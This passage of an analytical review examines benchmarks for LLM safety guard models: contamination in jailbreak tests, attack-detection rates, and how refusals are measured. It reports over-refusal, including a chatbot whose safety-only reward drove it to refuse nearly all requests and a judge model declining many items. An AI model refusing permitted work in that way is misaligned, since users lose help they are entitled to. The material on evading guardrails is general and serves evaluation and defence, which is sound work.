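If a guard model's training data included the public test prompts, its scores on them would be too high, a problem known as contamination. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, looked for it by testing ten guard models on public prompts and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests that the 57-point gap may reflect contamination or overfitting to public benchmarks.

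Part of the gap comes from how Young composed the two sets. The study reports 1,445 prompts, but the sources it lists add up to 1,545. The extra 100 appear to be JailbreakBench's benign prompts, since the totals for harmful (935) and benign (510) prompts are correct without them. That leaves 800 harmful and 500 benign prompts in the public set, and 135 harmful and 10 benign prompts in the new set. A guard model that allowed everything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a gap of 32 points even without contamination.

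A fairer comparison uses only the harmful prompts. Young does not report results for these prompts separately for each set, but the published accuracies allow them to be calculated to within a few points. The table gives ranges because it is uncertain how each model handled the ten benign prompts in the new set.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
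|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Allowing everything | 38.5% | 6.9% | 0% | 0% |

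Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy is 26 points lower on the new set than on the public prompts, but it catches about the same share of harmful prompts in both, so the drop comes from the mix of prompts. The mix does not fully explain the declines of Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and the larger Granite Guardian. Qwen3Guard catches a much smaller share of the new harmful prompts than of the public ones, and its lead over Llama Guard 3 8B shrinks from almost 70 points to probably about ten.

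Contamination is one possible cause, but the new prompts also differ in kind from the public ones. Many present a request as research or ordinary business, such as "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?" Many people would find that question reasonable, and a guard model that allows it may be applying its policy correctly. Young reports high agreement on the labels (a kappa of 0.89) but acknowledges choosing attack styles that seemed likely to succeed. Young also concedes that the study cannot prove contamination and that the difference in prompt type could explain the gap. Testing new prompts written in the same styles as the public ones would give better evidence.

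Young also concludes that Llama Guard models are far too permissive, passing 97% to 99% of benign prompts and catching only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones. These ranges cover Llama Guard 3 8B and a version of the original model released by the community rather than Meta. They exclude Llama Guard 3 1B, which caught 57.6% of harmful prompts but passed only 64.1% of benign ones.

The test may also be unfair to Llama Guard. Of the 935 harmful prompts, 700 come from two public collections of jailbreaks, and Young counts "refuse" as the correct answer for all of them. If some of those prompts contain a disguise but no harmful request, "safe" is the right label under Llama Guard's policy.

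Young considers Granite Guardian 3.2 5B the best at generalizing because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. But it caught just half of the harmful prompts in each set and wrongly blocked 25.7% of benign ones. It explicitly allowed 12.5% of the harmful prompts, so its output for more than a third of them apparently counted as neither a block nor a pass. In 11.1% of its responses, it answered the prompt like a chatbot instead of classifying it. As with NVIDIA's garbled outputs, how much harm this does depends on how the operator's software handles a response without a valid label.

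### Results from 2026

Llama Guard still misses many attacks in more recent tests. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 detected between 49% and 100% of attacks, depending on which of ten jailbreak methods was used, with an average of 71%. It wrongly flagged only 0.1% of benign prompts, so an operator could probably lower its threshold to catch more attacks while keeping false alarms low.

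Qwen3Guard 8B beat both Llama Guard 3 8B and Llama Guard 4 on all ten detection scores in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), whose tests include attack prompts in English and Russian. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* marks scores that leaked test data may have affected, including two for an NVIDIA model but none for Qwen3Guard. This is some evidence that contamination alone doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's lead, although a leak could go unnoticed.

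*TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guard models on prompts, reasoning traces and final answers. Llama Guard 1, Llama Guard 3 8B, Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard all missed unsafe content much more often than they blocked safe content. Detection also varied by attack type and was particularly weak on encoded text.

In *TRACE*, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma blocked safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content. AI2's earlier filter test found the opposite for Llama Guard 2, which refused only two of 250 benign prompts but let through more than half of the attacks. IBM had also found that ShieldGemma flagged too little when it ran with a single policy. A guard model can thus look strict or permissive depending on the test data and how the tester runs it.

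## Detecting refusals

A response can be harmless without helping the user. Rao and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. A chatbot might explain the command, or it might refuse because it mistakes the question for a request for help with violence. Neither answer is harmful, so a guard model that judges only harm should label both "safe", and it would need a separate refusal label to tell them apart.

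Researchers use refusal labels to score safety tests, in which a chatbot should decline harmful requests. They also use them to measure over-refusal, the share of reasonable requests that a chatbot declines. For example, *Safety for Whom?* (2026) measures over-refusal as the share of answers to XSTest's 250 safe prompts that WildGuard labels as refusals.

Developers can also use refusal labels in training. The Qwen Team describes two ways of rewarding a small chatbot, Qwen3-4B, in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. The first rewarded any output that Qwen3Guard labelled safe. The chatbot learned to decline almost everything, and its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The second also used a helpfulness score, H, from another model:

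- unsafe output: the lower of −10 and H
- refusal: the lower of −5 and H
- anything else: H

With this reward, the refusal rate fell to 5.3%, while the share of safe answers rose from 64.7% to 98.1%. The Qwen Team measured these rates with WildGuard, so that it wasn't grading the chatbot with the same guard model that had trained it. (All these figures are for the chatbot's mode without written reasoning.)

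### What counts as a refusal

AI2's instructions to its annotators list three kinds of refusal: declining outright, steering the user towards something else, and doing part of a task while declining the rest. Answers with warnings count as compliance, as do answers that begin with a refusal but then help. So do bad answers that show no sign of refusing, such as instructions for a bath bomb when the user asked about a bomb. Correcting a false assumption also counts as compliance, as when a chatbot says Captain America has no social security number because he is fictional.

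Partial answers are the most debatable case. In one of AI2's examples, a user asks about the science and history of explosive devices, and the chatbot explains the science but declines to discuss the history. AI2 counts this as a refusal, though others might call it a mostly helpful answer. A chatbot that often gives partial answers will have a higher refusal rate under AI2's definition than under one that counts only outright refusals.

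AI2's annotators agreed more on refusals (a kappa of 0.72) than on harmful prompts (0.55) or harmful responses (0.50). IBM's annotators had a one-line definition, "An AI system declining to perform a requested task". Padhi and colleagues report that these annotators agreed less on refusals (0.689) than on any other response category except jailbreaking. AI2's detailed definition may have helped its annotators agree, although the two projects labelled different texts and may have calculated agreement differently.

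AI2 also trained WildGuard on difficult cases. Rao and colleagues found that an early version often mislabelled compliant answers that included caveats or warnings. They had GPT-4 write 1,167 refusals and 1,167 compliant answers of the kinds that version got wrong. Many of these imitate answers to XSTest prompts, which probably helps WildGuard on XSTest.

### Reading "safe" as a refusal

To include Llama Guard in their comparison of refusal detection, Rao and colleagues counted its "safe" label as a refusal and its "unsafe" label as compliance. Under this rule, a helpful answer about the Python process counts as a refusal.

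They used two test sets. One has 449 responses to XSTest prompts, of which 178 are refusals and 271 are compliant. The other is WildGuardTest, with 597 refusals and 1,180 compliant responses. F1 can also be calculated from counts, as twice the number of correct detections divided by the number of items the model detected plus the number it should have detected. A model that called every XSTest response a refusal would score

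2 × 178 / (449 + 178) = 0.568.

The table shows F1 for detecting refusals, with this baseline in the last row.

| Model | XSTest, all prompts | XSTest, harmful prompts | WildGuardTest, all prompts | WildGuardTest, harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.981 | 0.954 | 0.924 | 0.939 |
| WildGuard | 0.928 | 0.934 | 0.886 | 0.940 |
| LibrAI-LongFormer-ref | 0.743 | 0.805 | 0.701 | 0.841 |
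| HarmBench classifier (Llama) | 0.725 | – | 0.731 | 0.898 |
| Keyword list | 0.710 | 0.702 | 0.663 | 0.678 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.641 | 0.850 | 0.538 | 0.822 |
| Llama Guard 1 | 0.629 | 0.812 | 0.514 | 0.765 |
| Aegis Permissive | 0.485 | 0.490 | 0.469 | 0.671 |
| Aegis Defensive | 0.442 | 0.369 | 0.418 | 0.561 |
| Calling everything a refusal | 0.568 | 0.653 | 0.503 | – |

On all prompts, Llama Guard 2 does only slightly better than a model that calls everything a refusal. Llama Guard's low scores are mostly a result of the rule, since even a perfect harm classifier would do little better under it. Only 78 of the XSTest responses are harmful, so a perfect classifier would label about 371 "safe", including all 178 refusals, for an F1 of about 0.65, compared with Llama Guard 2's 0.641. On WildGuardTest, it would get about 0.58, compared with Llama Guard 2's 0.538.

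The rule is fairer on harmful prompts, because a compliant answer to a harmful request is usually harmful too. Llama Guard 2 scores 0.850 and 0.822 on these prompts, 8 to 12 points behind WildGuard. These scores still understate its ability, because at least about 25 of the 103 compliant answers to XSTest's harmful prompts are harmless. The Aegis models fall below the baseline even on XSTest's harmful prompts. They seem to flag many refusals as unsafe, which is consistent with their earlier low scores on responses.

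A weak harm classifier can still be fairly good at detecting refusals. The HarmBench classifier, built to judge whether a jailbreak succeeded, has an F1 of 0.457 for harmful responses on WildGuardTest, against 0.665 for Llama Guard 2. Yet it beats Llama Guard 2 on refusals by 19 points. Its output probably depends more on whether the chatbot did what the user asked than on whether the result was harmful.

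### The 26.4% figure

The abstract of the WildGuard paper reports "up to 26.4% improvement on refusal detection" over existing open models. This figure compares WildGuard with LibrAI-LongFormer-ref, an open classifier trained specifically to detect refusals, and not with Llama Guard 2, the only open rival that the abstract names. The improvement is relative. WildGuard scores 0.886 and LibrAI-LongFormer-ref scores 0.701, a difference of 18.5 points. WildGuard's lead over the HarmBench classifier, the best open competitor on this test, is 21.2%, or 15.5 points.

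According to the same abstract, WildGuard beats GPT-4 by up to 3.9% at identifying harmful prompts. That figure is a difference in points, measured on adversarial prompts. At detecting refusals, GPT-4 scores higher than WildGuard in three of the table's four columns.

The comparison with LibrAI-LongFormer-ref may also be too favourable to WildGuard. That classifier sorts answers into six classes, from unwilling to fully compliant. Rao and colleagues counted only the last class as compliance, which excludes answers containing doubts about their own accuracy or objections to an opinion in the prompt. AI2's annotators would have labelled many such answers compliant. A different cutoff might have raised the classifier's score, which was only three to four points above a keyword list's.

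### IBM's refusal scores

Padhi and colleagues ran a similar test on the same XSTest responses. IBM's Granite Guardian 8B had a lower F1 than Llama Guard 2 on all prompts (0.401 against 0.428) and on harmful prompts (0.781 against 0.805).

These scores are not comparable with AI2's, because IBM measured how well the models detect compliance, while AI2 measured how well they detect refusals. The two published scores for Llama Guard 2 could even describe the same output. Suppose it flagged 74 of the 271 compliant responses and 1 of the 178 refusals. It would then have labelled 374 responses "safe", 177 of them refusals:

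- AI2's method: 2 × 177 / (374 + 178) = 0.641
- IBM's method: 2 × 74 / (75 + 271) = 0.428

Both match the published figures. Granite Guardian's 0.401 converts in the same way to at most about 0.64 on AI2's scale, far below WildGuard's 0.928.

IBM's version also gives a higher score to a model that flags everything (0.75) than to a perfect harm classifier, which would flag only the 78 harmful responses and score about 0.45. Granite Guardian's result on all prompts is therefore weak evidence about its quality as a guard model. Including this version also lowers the pooled F1 that IBM reports for every model.

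Padhi and colleagues also report AUC, the probability that a random compliant response gets a higher risk score than a random refusal (0.5 is chance). Llama Guard 2 has an AUC of 0.824 and Granite Guardian 8B has 0.786, so their risk scores contain some information about refusals that is missing from their labels. This isn't true of every guard model, as Llama Guard 3 8B has an AUC of only 0.558.

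### Qwen3Guard and later comparisons

Of the five rivals, only WildGuard and Qwen3Guard have a refusal output, and Alibaba compares Qwen3Guard only with WildGuard. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives WildGuard's F1 on XSTest as 0.933, which matches the score of an experimental version that AI2 trained only on refusals. The released WildGuard scored 0.928. The next table uses the released model's scores and adds those of another experimental version, which AI2 trained from Google's Gemma 7B instead of Mistral 7B.

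| Model | XSTest | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, released version | 0.928 | 0.886 |
| WildGuard, trained from Gemma 7B | 0.937 | 0.901 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.933 | 0.894 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 0.946 | 0.902 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.926 | 0.900 |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are about equally good at detecting refusals. Qwen3Guard 4B leads the released WildGuard by less than two points on each test, which on XSTest is only a handful of the 449 responses. Changing WildGuard's base model removes about half of the lead on XSTest and nearly all of it on WildGuardTest. The largest Qwen3Guard does slightly worse than WildGuard on XSTest.

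Qwen3Guard tends to overcount refusals. On WildGuardTest, the 4B model has a recall of 0.984 but a precision of 0.833, so about one in six of the responses it classifies as refusals is compliant. Its refusal rate on this set would be about 40%, compared with 34% based on human labels.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) got similar results in *RealGuard*. They report an average refusal F1 of 0.894 for WildGuard, 0.903 to 0.911 for the Qwen3Guard models, and 0.896 for Roblox Guard, from the games company Roblox. They mark Llama Guard 3 and 4 as not supporting the task. Their tests seem to use the same XSTest and WildGuardTest responses, so the results are a useful check on Alibaba's measurements but don't show how the models perform on new data.

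*GuardReasoner* (2025) gives refusal scores for Llama Guard, but some are wrong. Its table lists an F1 of 0.908 for Llama Guard 2 on XSTest refusals, which is the score AI2 published for harmful responses. The correct figure is 0.641. The table has the same mistake for Llama Guard 1, both Aegis models and WildGuard. With the correct figure, Llama Guard 2's average over the two test sets falls from 0.619 to about 0.56, the same as Llama Guard 3's.

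*GuardReasoner* also shows that general chatbots used as judges can decline to process many items. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, declined an average of 46% of items across the three guard tasks. The researchers counted each of these as a verdict of "harmful" or "refused", which probably contributed to the model's low refusal F1 of 0.652.

All these refusal tests are in English. *AfriGuard* (2026) provides a dataset and refusal detectors for African languages, and warns that differences in language proficiency can cause overestimates of how well chatbots refuse.

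### Checks against human labels

Many researchers still detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a keyword list had a precision of 93.0% on 200 answers from 32 models, but it missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined less directly. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels on 94.0% of the same answers. Phrase matching can also overcount refusals. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), it found more refusals than human annotators did and agreed with them on 80.0% of answers.

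The choice of detector can change a study's conclusion. In *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), one version of the language model LLaDA refused 53.5% of unsafe XSTest prompts according to a search for stock refusal openings, and 97.5% according to WildGuard. Someone using only the search could conclude that the model complied with almost half of the unsafe requests.

Some researchers use Llama Guard to detect refusals, although it has no refusal label. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that an 8B Llama Guard model classified answers to 50 harmful instructions with 0.86 accuracy, compared with 0.68 for a list of phrases. The test is small, but its result agrees with AI2's finding that "safe" is a reasonable stand-in for "refused" when every prompt is harmful. It would not support using Llama Guard to measure over-refusal, where the prompts are benign.

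*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed check of WildGuard. Three of the researchers labelled a chatbot's responses to all 450 XSTest prompts. On the 401 responses where all three agreed, WildGuard matched their label 96.3% of the time, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. Pairs of annotators agreed on 89.7% to 95.3% of all 450 responses, so WildGuard was about as reliable as a person on the clear cases.

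Over all 450 responses, WildGuard matched the majority label 89.5% of the time. These percentages imply that it agreed with the majority on only about 17 of the 49 disputed responses. In the examples Joad and colleagues give, the chatbot asks for clarification, or says it can't do something and then offers partial help, and WildGuard calls the response a refusal. They consider these cases ambiguous rather than systematic errors. But if WildGuard usually calls such responses refusals, as its training on partial refusals would suggest, it will overstate over-refusal for chatbots that often ask questions or give partial answers.
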